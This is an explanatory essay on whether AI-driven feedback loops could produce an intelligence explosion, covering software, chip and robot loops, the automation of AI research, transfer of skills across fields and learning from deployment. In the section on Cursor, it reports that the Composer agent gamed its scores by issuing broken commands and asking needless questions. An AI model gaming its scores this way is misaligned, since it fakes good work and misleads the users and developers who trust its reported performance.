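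Forethought's estimate for chip technology starts from a past r of about 5, which matches Jones's data on chips. Forethought reduces this to 3 because human thinking is only about 60 per cent of the input to chip research. It then roughly doubles the figure, because better chips also let companies train better models, and lowers it to about 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made. The 65 per cent chance seems low for an r of 4, but many experts think current chip-making methods are close to their physical limits.

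The argument for the production loop is simpler. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so r is at least 1 unless raw materials become much harder to extract. Any improvement in the robots raises r.

Forethought adds the values of r when loops run together. A software loop and a chip-technology loop, each with an r of 0.7, would both fade if run alone, but together they would reach 1.4 and accelerate. If extra computing power stopped making AI more capable, however, both kinds of chip loop would weaken.

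The loops differ greatly in speed. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes one camp that expects a software-driven explosion lasting 3 to 12 months and another that expects the chip and robot loops to build up over 5 to 20 years. New chip designs need new manufacturing lines, and Ord thinks replacing today's chip-making technology could take decades. Robots might multiply faster. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world's car factories could make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year if they switched to producing them. It also cites an Epoch AI model in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 each make the economy grow by 30 per cent a year, doubling output in under three years.

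Only the chip-production loop requires wide deployment from the start, because it needs AI and robots in construction, energy, materials and manufacturing. The software loop can run inside one company. The chip-technology loop needs AI in a handful of companies, although someone still has to build factories for the new designs. Forethought therefore gives the chip-production loop, which most resembles Erdil and Barnett's general automation explosion, the best odds of accelerating. Forethought differs from them mainly in giving the software loop an even chance of accelerating first.

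A single company can also get more chips without an increase in total production. As its models improve, it can use its revenue and its investors' money to buy a larger share of the world's supply. Cunningham and colleagues think this could speed up AI progress without much effect on the wider economy. The company can do this only until it has bought most of the world's chips.

Expanding computing power eventually requires building more data centres, which opponents can try to block. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

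## Which jobs AI can take over first

The software feedback loop can start only when AI does most of what AI researchers do, so when it starts depends on how hard research is to automate compared with other work. Erdil and Barnett think research is among the harder jobs to automate. In their essay for Epoch AI, they argue that a system able to do all of a researcher's job, including using equipment, working in a team and carrying out long projects, could already do most other jobs. They expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary work in many industries before it takes over research, and science to speed up greatly only afterwards.

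### The tasks of a medical scientist

Their main evidence comes from O\*NET, an American survey that describes about 1,000 occupations and rates how important each task is to the job. They asked whether someone could do each of the 14 tasks listed for medical scientists using only language, logic and mathematics, including by writing reports and code.

| Importance | Task | Abstract reasoning alone? |
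|---|---|---|
| 92 | Handle toxic materials safely | No |
| 91 | Evaluate the effects of drugs, gases and microbes | No |
| 87 | Plan and direct studies of disease and treatment | No |
| 87 | Prepare and analyse organ, tissue and cell samples | No |
| 82 | Standardise drug doses and manufacturing methods | Yes |
| 78 | Develop research methods and instruments, and present findings | No |
| 78 | Teach medical principles and laboratory procedures | Yes |
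| 77 | Study the health of animals and people | No |
| 75 | Write journal articles | Yes |
| 75 | Apply for research grants | Yes |
| 73 | Investigate how diseases start and spread | No |
| 70 | Use equipment such as electron microscopes | No |
| 67 | Advise health departments and industry on safety standards | Yes |
| 60 | Advise doctors and others on medical uses of science | Yes |

They answered yes for 6 of the 14 tasks, including only one of the five most important. Weighting the tasks by importance lowers the share only slightly, from 43 per cent to 40.

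They then asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, to sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations into three groups: tasks that need only abstract reasoning, tasks that need skilled computer use but not physical presence, and tasks that must be done in person. They concluded that much of research consists of physical work and long, independent effort.

The labels support the claim that an AI that could only reason could not replace a scientist. They are much weaker evidence about which jobs AI will take over first, because Erdil and Barnett labelled only research jobs. They contrast research with ordinary jobs such as retail work and estate agency, but retail workers have to stock shelves and estate agents have to show people round houses. If ordinary jobs involve more physical work than research does, the same method would predict that research is automated early.

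The labels also depend on how one reads vague task descriptions. Planning studies and investigating how diseases spread are both labeled "no", though much of each is reasoning. Changing those two labels would bring the count to 8 of 14 tasks. The count also doesn't measure how many hours each task takes.

A better method is to observe which tasks AI completes. Anthropic did something like this in the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a study of how people use its Claude models. When it weighted each task in a job by the task's importance and Claude's success rate, the ranking of jobs most exposed to AI changed. Claude could do large parts of the work of both data-entry clerks and database architects. Data entry is routine and database architecture takes years of training, so how hard a job is for people seems a poor guide to when AI will learn it.

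### Reasons to expect AI research to go early

Chan and colleagues, among others, doubt Erdil and Barnett's forecast. They cite researchers' pay, the value of exceptional ability, the limited harm from failed attempts, light regulation, and what AI companies know about their own work.

Pay affects which jobs AI takes over first if the first systems able to do a whole job are expensive to run. A system that costs $100 an hour would save money if it replaced an AI researcher who earns $500 an hour, but not if it replaced a clerk who earns $20. It could also save money by replacing other highly paid workers, such as surgeons, lawyers and fund managers. But the cost of running a model of fixed ability has fallen quickly. If it halves every 3.6 months, the fastest of the estimates behind Eth and Davidson's figure for software progress, the $100 falls to $20 in a little over eight months. High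 pay could therefore put AI research ahead of clerical work by some months, which would matter mainly if the software loop were already strong.

Wages may understate what automation is worth to an AI company, though. Erdil and Barnett argue that firms have little incentive to automate research because most of the benefit of research goes to others. But an AI company can keep a better training method secret and use it in its next model, so it probably captures more of the benefit than a drug company that has to publish its patents. Chan and colleagues expect automated research to give a company a major advantage over its competitors.

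Exceptional ability matters more in research than in most jobs. An exceptional researcher may achieve many times as much as an average one, while an exceptional cashier can't serve many more customers than a good one. An AI that reasons better than people but can't run a shop would therefore be most useful in research, provided it is strong in the abilities that make researchers exceptional. If the best researchers stand out for their judgement about which problems to work on, an AI with great technical skill and poor judgement would be more like a large staff of assistants than an exceptional researcher.

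Research also tolerates failure. A surgeon who fails one time in ten is dangerous, but a researcher who has one good idea in ten is doing well. The advantage depends on the cost of finding out which idea is the good one. Suppose an AI proposes 100 ideas, of which five are good. If a person needs a day to judge each, every good idea costs 20 days of staff time, whereas an automatic test could sort them overnight. (The experiments would still use chips.)

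Two results in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* show how well AI can do research tasks that have an automatic test. In one, Claude has to make the code that trains a small model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is. In the other, agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

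AI research is lightly regulated, unlike medicine, where the law often requires a qualified person, but so is most office work. Regulation of AI research may also tighten. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown in the same week that the company described its progress. Such rules would restrict automated AI research well before automated bookkeeping.

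The best-supported reason to expect AI to take over AI research first is that AI companies know their own work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop of researchers, officials and forecasters, describes two advantages that staff at leading AI companies have over other users. They know the models' strengths and weaknesses, so they can choose and describe tasks accordingly, and they develop and test new models on their own work, which they know best. One participant had used his company's internal tools to generate about a thousand simulated tasks for training future models, far more than he could have written himself. Companies such as Mechanize hope to remove this advantage by building similar training material for other jobs, but AI companies started with material from their own work.

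### AI research without the laboratory

The two strongest reasons, clear tests and knowledge of the work, apply much more to AI research than to medicine or chemistry. Most of Erdil and Barnett's evidence concerns scientists who handle materials. Toner and colleagues divide AI research between scientists, who propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and allocate computing power, and engineers, who write code, fix bugs, monitor experiments and collect data. Both groups can do almost all of this work at a computer. The next table compares the two kinds of research on the obstacles that Erdil and Barnett name.

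| Obstacle | Medical research | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Handling materials and equipment | Part of most of the important tasks | Very little, apart from maintaining data centres |
| Operating software | Laboratory and office programs | Mostly code and typed commands, which suit AI well |
| Working with people | Patients, technicians, officials, other scientists | Mainly colleagues, and fewer of them as agents do more |
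| Keeping long projects on course | Needed | Needed |

Separating AI research from other research removes much of the disagreement. Robots may take many years to learn laboratory work, and AI could automate AI research in the meantime while medical scientists kept their jobs. Erdil and Barnett would then be right about research in general but wrong about the one branch that the research-centred view depends on. Their claim that a system able to replace researchers could do most other jobs also fails for AI research as currently done, because a system could do that research without being able to do the physical work of nurses and builders.

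An AI that could do everything an AI researcher does could perhaps do most other computer-based jobs, because lawyers, managers and consultants also have to cooperate and keep long projects on course. This depends on whether skill at AI research carries over to other work. Even if it does, AI could do most of an AI researcher's tasks long before it can do all of them.

### What the AI companies report

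In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before the company released Claude Code in early 2025. That figure covers lines that reached production, and Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more when they include scripts and experimental code. Google has said that it uses AI in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or research ideas, though the statement Chan and colleagues quote does not include a percentage.

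AI can write a large share of engineers' code while raising their productivity much less. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, guessed that engineers would probably be less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code, because AI makes it easy to write a lot of code that isn't worth much. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

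The companies also disagree with outsiders about how much such gains speed up AI progress. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a much lower guess, that researchers would need to work about five times as fast. If Redwood is right, a fourfold productivity gain among Anthropic's staff would have had a large effect on its models, so either the acceleration was already well under way or the staff overestimated their gains.

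Anthropic says choosing goals is still Claude's main weakness. The company's most encouraging evidence is a comparison in which a Claude model judged Mythos Preview's proposed next step better than the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. But Anthropic picked those 129 moments because the researcher then went on a detour. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The improvement over earlier models is still informative, since all the models faced the same moments, but the results don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

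In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, an index of how much of its AI research Claude carries out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, using a six-level scale that Epoch AI had proposed.

| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Nothing, occasional help, or real help with a task that a person drives | Under 10% |
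| 3, "collaborates" | Large parts of the task, under close direction | About two-thirds |
| 4, "leads" | Most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises | 26% |
| 5, "autonomous" | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | None |

The share at level 4 has risen very fast, from below 1 per cent in February. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But "leads" is easy to misread, because at level 4 a person still decides what the task is, corrects the AI when it goes wrong and approves the result. The index therefore shows that Anthropic's staff now delegate much larger pieces of work, but it provides little evidence about who chooses the research.

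OpenAI announced in the same month that it had an automated "research intern". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, this means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Sam Altman had set the deadline in October 2025, and OpenAI itself judged whether it had met it. The definition doesn't include a required success rate, and OpenAI estimates that in October its agents still failed at more than half of two- to four-hour tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays of agent labour measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

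### An independent test

All these figures come from companies that chose what to measure and, in most cases, did the measuring. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, provide evidence from outside. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet published, so that no model could have seen the answers. One paper concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model that works on tables of data meets data unlike its training examples. The test ran as follows:

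1. The papers' authors wrote out the research question without hinting at promising approaches.
2. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, extra credit for experiments, and access to the web.
3. Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to send their drafts to AI reviewers, with rules about how often to do so.
4. The original authors graded the finished papers as they would grade a conference submission.

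The authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Before the test, the median estimate among 12 of the collaborators was a 30 per cent chance of at least a weak acceptance.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in the program that controlled them. Most of the collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original authors were impressed by the literature reviews and found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own.

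The agents did much worse at deciding what to do with those hypotheses. They started with their most ambitious idea, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, and dropped it when the result was poor. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours. Both agents then presented weak negative results as findings. Viet Nguyen, one of the paper's authors, objected that an agent had tried a few signals inside a model and concluded that no useful signal existed.

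Feedback didn't help much. The AI reviewers raised many of the criticisms that the authors later made, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of trying something else. They left more than half of their budget for running the model unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

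The test covered only two papers and five runs, including pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on a different approach to the same question. But the scores were so low that grader bias probably doesn't explain them, and agents did similarly badly when Owen and Bye gave them a whole research project. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better.

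Other AI-written papers have passed peer review, including a workshop paper that Chan and colleagues cite. Kirgis and colleagues give good reasons to discount these successes. A developer can submit many papers and report only the accepted ones. And when NeurIPS ran its review process with two separate committees, about half the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review.

It is harder to say how much AI progress depends on this kind of open-ended research. Anthropic argues that great ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents that excel at engineering and at tasks with a clear score could speed up AI progress a great deal even if they still write bad papers. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is like this.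 Toner and colleagues found that experts at their workshop made different assumptions about how AI research works, and so might interpret the same new data in opposite ways.

### How the 2025 forecast has fared

Erdil and Barnett forecast which jobs AI would take over completely. By late 2026 AI had not completely taken over either AI research or a large share of ordinary jobs, so their forecast could still prove right. Their account of the obstacles has held up well. They stressed the ability to manage long projects, and agents that lose track of instructions, misjudge deadlines and abandon a plan after five hours lack that ability.

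So far, events seem to differ from the order that the deployment-centred view describes. AI companies have handed over much of their own daily work to AI, while evidence of productivity gains across the wider economy remains mixed. The companies may have been early because so much AI research is programming. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, remarks that coding agents took off at OpenAI in 2026 as they did for "pretty much everyone else". If he is right, the first occupation AI transformed was programming, which is found in every industry and also makes up a large part of AI research. The deployment-centred view would then fit events better than the companies' figures suggest at first, but the early stages of automating research could still begin before AI learned most other jobs.

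### A list of tasks for AI research

Better evidence would need a precise description of what AI researchers do. The survey that Erdil and Barnett used is too vague for this, as Epoch AI's own staff have since concluded. Its closest occupation to AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first of that job's 15 tasks is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computers, which could describe nearly everything an AI engineer does.

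Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list, with over 60 tasks in six categories that follow the stages of a research project. The category for running things, for example, includes several tasks each for monitoring training runs, keeping large groups of chips working, and keeping the service to customers reliable. The paper splits a task in two whenever AI might plausibly automate the parts at very different times. The divisions are finer for work that calls for research taste, such as deciding whether to try a training method at larger scale, because experts disagree most about those decisions.

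Each task was rated from 0 to 5, on the scale Anthropic later used for its index. Repeating the ratings would show how the share of automated tasks changes. Companies could sort their records of AI use by task, and surveys could ask researchers how much AI helps with each one. The task list would also make benchmark scores easier to interpret. An AI that can adjust a small language model can do part of the job, but it may still be unable to manage five projects at once with no clear measure of success.

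The ratings are the compilers' judgement, and the compilers invite corrections from people who do the work. Even with perfect ratings, the share of tasks that AI can do would be an unreliable guide to the speed of research. If AI fully automated 57 of 60 tasks but the other three had taken up a quarter of researchers' time, 95 per cent of the list would be complete but research could go at most four times as fast. The right measure also depends on which tasks AI workers would still need to do. People write memos to tell colleagues what they have found, but AI agents might share results differently. Epoch AI's staff add that future systems may improve AI by methods quite unlike those human researchers use, in which case a list based on today's jobs would miss the most important work.

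## Whether skill at AI research carries over to other work

If AI took over AI research and improved its own software faster every month, little would change outside the AI companies unless the better software also made AI better at medicine, management, robotics and most other work. The research-centred view depends on this happening soon. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could quickly take AI past human experts in most fields, but Reed doubts that automated AI research would be enough.

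### Why the gains might spread

Better training methods have usually improved models at many kinds of task at once. A company whose software becomes twice as efficient can train a model as if it had twice as many chips, and larger training runs have made models better in most fields.

A shortage of data could keep skill at AI research from carrying over to other work. Models first learned mostly from internet text, and Chan and colleagues expect the supply to grow too slowly to sustain the current pace of progress beyond 2028. In maths and coding, companies have reduced the problem with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think that models could relieve data shortages more widely by practising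 in simulations and in the real world. Chan and colleagues are less sure. An AI agent can change a training program and soon see whether the change helped, but advances in biology may depend on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback.

Automated researchers could also work on reducing the shortage. Cunningham and colleagues note that companies are only beginning to learn how to build good environments for models to practise in, and that AI could help design them. A company with a million AI researchers could have some of them build simulated law offices and hospital wards. It would be hard to make the simulations accurate where nobody has recorded how the work is done.

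### A model of narrow and broad ability

Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which are useful for improving AI algorithms, from broad capabilities, which produce value in the rest of the economy. Better algorithms may also raise broad capabilities, but only narrow ones contribute to the software feedback loop, so software progress can accelerate with little effect on the rest of the economy.

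The speed at which broad ability grows depends on the speed of software progress and on the pass-through, which is the percentage by which broad ability rises when software efficiency rises by 1 per cent. If the pass-through stays constant, broad ability accelerates along with the software. If it falls fast enough, broad ability slows down. The authors' extra term, the superelasticity, is the percentage by which the pass-through itself changes when software efficiency rises by 1 per cent. Broad ability accelerates if

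strength of the software loop + superelasticity > 1

The strength of the loop is the percentage increase in the flow of new improvements when software efficiency rises by 1 per cent. In the growth equation it equals 1 + λ − β, or about 1.4 with the values that Chan and colleagues use.

The next table gives an example with that strength. At the start, software efficiency is doubling once a year and AI is raising output by 10 per cent a year. Output rises in proportion to broad ability. All rows but the last show the point at which software is 32 times as efficient, which takes a little under three years.

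| | Superelasticity 0 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of software progress, compared with the start | 4 times | 4 times | 4 times |
| Effect on output of each further doubling of efficiency | the same | half | one-eighth |
| Speed of output growth, compared with the start | 4 times | twice | half |
| Total rise in output so far | 61% | 41% | 22% |
| Total rise with unlimited software efficiency | no limit | 99% | 26% |

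Compared with the start, software in the last column is improving four times as fast and output is growing half as fast. In the middle column, output accelerates, but even perfect software would only double it. So an economy can meet the condition for acceleration and still gain less than the word "explosion" suggests.

The pass-through can shrink as costs fall. If AI already does a job for $100 of computing, the first doubling of efficiency saves $50, the second $25 and the third $12.50. Each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, which is a superelasticity of −1. Genewein and colleagues make a good case that lower costs still matter. They estimate that the computing cost of a fixed task falls at least fourfold a year from better chips and software combined. At a fourfold rate, work costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, and many uses that are now too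 expensive would become worthwhile. But once a use is cheap, making it even cheaper adds little, so lasting acceleration needs AI that can do new things.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the pass-through could fall if larger training runs were enough to beat people at optimising algorithms but other skills needed data that nobody had. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. When they treat AI ability as a single quantity, however, their best guess is that the superelasticity is close to zero, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. This trend is weak evidence about broad ability, since the index combines benchmarks, which people mostly build for tasks that are easy to mark. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in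 the near term.

They also call the sharp division a strong simplification. Narrow progress would probably extend to other work that a computer can check, including much of mathematics and programming, with real economic effects. An AI company could then solve famous mathematical problems and discover new materials through computational chemistry while progress in messier fields remained slow.

### What practice in one field does for others

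A better training method might work in every field if a company has data from each. In a small-scale example, *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) presents a training method for medical models and also tests it on writing and law. On one legal benchmark, a small model scored 42 before training, 65 after a standard combination of methods and 67 after the new one. The method carried over easily, but training the legal model took 10,000 legal questions, and the standard combination would have produced most of the gain.

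The research-centred view would be much stronger if practice in one field directly improved performance in others. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models trained by reinforcement learning with the versions they were made from. Models that had practised maths, code or both gained 11 percentage points on maths tests and 6 on code, but lost 0.3 points on tests of law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. The researchers then trained copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each, with every copy practising a single area. Practice in maths helped with code, but practice in either made the model worse at the knowledge-heavy tests. Longer training widened the gap between the practised field and the rest, and larger models carried their gains over no better than smaller ones.

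These results provide only limited evidence. The copy that practised knowledge-heavy problems also got worse at knowledge-heavy tests, so its training may have failed. One model scored about 3 per cent on a medical test whose answers are yes, no or maybe, while guessing would score about a third. Some of the scores may therefore depend on whether a model answered in the expected format.

Other experiments give mixed results. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training on maths helped with puzzles but often reduced coding ability, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found for code. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) examined more than 20 open models that were good at maths and found that the improvement carried over to other tasks in only some of them. The starting model may explain much of the inconsistency. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*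 (2026), two models were trained on the same maths problems, and on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

Practice through reinforcement learning may mostly bring out what a model has already learned from its original training data. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) proposes this to explain why maths, code and science benefited from practice in other fields, while logic, simulation and work with tables improved mainly through practice in the same field. The results in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) fit this explanation, since practice on ordinary chat requests, with another model scoring the answers, improved maths and coding nearly as much as practice on maths did. If the explanation is right, reinforcement learning would help least with jobs that have left few written records, such as managing a team or repairing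 a boiler.

*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) reports the most encouraging result for wide transfer. A mid-sized model that practised medical tasks improved by 7.4 points on finance, 5.6 on law, 13.2 on chemistry and 11.0 on consulting. With unrepaired scoring rules, the model gained 1.2 points on the combined finance and law test, compared with 6.6 after the method had repaired them. Automated AI researchers could do this work of improving scoring rules. However, these professional tests mark answers against lists of criteria, so the model may partly have learned to cover more of the expected points.

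The ability to see work through to completion may also carry over. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.7 Code, an open coding model, improved by 4.7 to 20.0 points on six other coding benchmarks after training on 1,700 tasks. One benchmark consists of projects that take several hours, longer than anything in its training, and the model completed five of 20, up from one. Comparing its work before and after training suggested that it had learned "a way of finishing work" more than new facts about programming. Lawyers and managers also need to finish work, and long projects are among the obstacles that Erdil and Barnett stress. But all six benchmarks test coding, so the experiment doesn't show whether the habit would carry over to other professions.

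Leading companies train much larger models on many fields at once, so none of these experiments closely matches what an automated AI company would do. Even so, the results suggest it is a poor assumption that skill at maths and code automatically carries over to everything else.

### Where the strongest systems excel

The best systems are also uneven in their abilities. Genewein and colleagues list recent achievements, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, many in a language that lets a computer check the proofs. AI has also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. A computer can do much of the checking in all three cases. The list also includes AI agents that compete to propose new uses for existing drugs,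 but only experiments can show whether the proposals work.

AI's skills are also uneven within AI research. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering but wrote poor papers. Chan and colleagues accept that AI could become superhuman at mathematics or cyber operations long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond.

### Benchmark scores and accepted work

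Even in programming, an answer that passes an automatic check may not be good enough to use. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) tested this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that asks AI to fix real faults in open-source software and then runs tests on the result. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program.) The study ran as follows:

1. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects.
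2. They reviewed 296 AI-written fixes from five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.
3. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted in the past, and approved only 68 per cent of them.
4. METR therefore scaled the AI results, so that an approval rate of 34 per cent counts as 50.

After this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. The models' approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. Some rejected fixes were badly written, but others broke another part of the program or failed to solve the original problem.

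METR does not claim that the models were incapable of better work. Each had one attempt and no chance to respond to criticism, which a human programmer would normally have, and better instructions might have solved many of the problems. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the exact share is out of date. Automatic tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that this can happen when tests are written to confirm one particular change, though METR found it in only one of the 27 issues it checked.

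If maintainers always accept the same share of the fixes that pass, accepted work grows in the same proportion as the scores, so the rejections do not affect the question of acceleration. METR found that approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the scores did, but this does not by itself show that the share is falling. If scores rise from 40 to 80 per cent while approval rises from 20 to 40, the gap in points doubles even though maintainers still accept half of the fixes that pass. METR also considers the trend weak evidence. When the sample includes only models that were the best of their time, the difference falls to 4.1 points a year and is not statistically significant.

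### A more efficient way to learn

A system that is good only at AI research could discover something that makes broad progress much easier, without anyone first collecting more data. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning after release. Suppose an AI needs 10,000 labeled examples to learn a profession, and an expert charges $100 to prepare each one. The data would cost $1 million per profession, or $1 billion for a thousand professions. A method that needed only 100 examples per profession would cut the total to $10 million and make it far easier for AI to enter fields where data are scarce.

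They are unsure that automated researchers would find such a method. Agents that are good at raising benchmark scores might be poor at making major breakthroughs, in which case the narrow loop might keep producing only narrow improvements. However, researchers can measure learning efficiency automatically by giving a model an unfamiliar game or programming language and counting the examples it needs. AI agents already pursue this sort of target well.

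A method that learns quickly from tests like these might still be less effective in other work. An AI that learns better needs fewer examples, but each result still takes as long to arrive. A manager may wait a year to find out whether a reorganisation worked, and a patient's response to treatment can take as long. Robots also need hardware that can do the job, and Genewein and colleagues leave progress in general robotics out of their forecasts.

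### Signs that the gains are spreading

An AI company could measure this carryover most directly by training two models on the same legal or medical data, one with last year's methods and the other with this year's, and asking lawyers or doctors to judge their work without knowing which was which. Repeating this every few months would show whether software improvements were adding more or less to ability in those fields. METR could also repeat its study of maintainers with newer models and track the proportion of test-passing fixes that the maintainers accept.

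If models had gained a more efficient way to learn, they would need fewer and fewer examples to reach a given standard in an unfamiliar profession. Spending on data would be another clue. If models improved at law only when a company bought more legal data, faster AI research would be contributing little there, but if they kept improving while that spending stayed flat, the gains would probably come from better methods. Cunningham and colleagues found very few estimates of what AI companies spend on data.

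## Learning from use in the real economy

Besides buying data, AI companies can train on the records that lawyers, doctors and other users leave when they work with an AI model, if those customers agree. Another argument for the deployment-centred view is that, if AI can master most jobs only by doing them, wide use must come before AI that surpasses people across the economy, however quickly automated researchers improve the software.

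### What a model can learn at work

Use can improve a model in at least four ways:

- Successes and failures: an AI agent that prepares tax returns leaves a log of every step, and the developer can train the next version to repeat the steps behind the returns that the tax office accepted.
- Customers' choices: someone who keeps, edits or deletes an AI's draft is grading it at no charge.
- Private records: call transcripts, a law firm's past cases and a fund's investment decisions rarely reach the internet, but a firm may share them to get a tool that knows its business.
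- Pooled experience: an accountant's lessons mostly stay in one head, whereas a thousand copies of a model could combine theirs.

Developers can already use logs, choices and private records by periodically training a new version of a model on them. Pooling experience as it builds up would require continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from its work after release and retain what it learns. Today's models mostly write notes that the next session reads.

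### A code editor that trains on its users

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, trains its models on what its users do. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor takes one and a half to two hours to release a new version and collect enough user responses for the next round of training.

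The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If programmers had been accepting 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79, accept 30 and dismiss 49 instead of 70. The model seems mainly to have learned to withhold suggestions that programmers would have dismissed.

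Cursor also retrains Composer, an agent that edits whole programs, and can release a new version every five hours. It trains on real users because it can simulate a computer accurately but not a programmer. In a test of Composer 1.5, according to daily.dev, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. Daily Dose of Data Science suggests that such gains compound because new versions arrive so often, but they couldn't compound at that rate for long. If each version kept 2.28 per cent more edits than the last, the number of surviving edits would double in less than a week.

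Composer also learned to game its scores. It avoided bad marks by issuing broken commands, and it put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. A model trained on real users can still score well without doing the job.

Most of Composer's ability probably comes from sources other than its users. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor built the later Composer 2.5 by training Kimi 2.5, an open model, on a large collection of code and letting it practise in a simulated version of the editor. Composer 2.5 ranked third on one independent index of coding agents. Programming also suits learning from users unusually well, because a programmer can reject a bad suggestion within seconds, while a client may take a year to discover that a contract is bad.

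### Patel's broadly deployed intelligence explosion

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, thinks learning on the job will eventually matter far more than this. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he says he spent over 100 hours building AI tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help him write, and he rates their work five out of ten. A model could learn his taste from his corrections during a session, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. He compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of beginners, each of whom tries once and leaves written notes for the next. No set of notes would let a beginner play well on the first try.

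Patel guessed that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, even if companies collected more data about each job. But he expected a sudden jump in AI's value once models could learn as employees do. Copies of one model would work throughout the economy, learn from their jobs and combine what they learned. Ten thousand copies in different jobs would gather 10,000 years of experience in a year, and every copy could use all of it. Patel called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" and thought the model might become superintelligent quite quickly without any further progress in algorithms.

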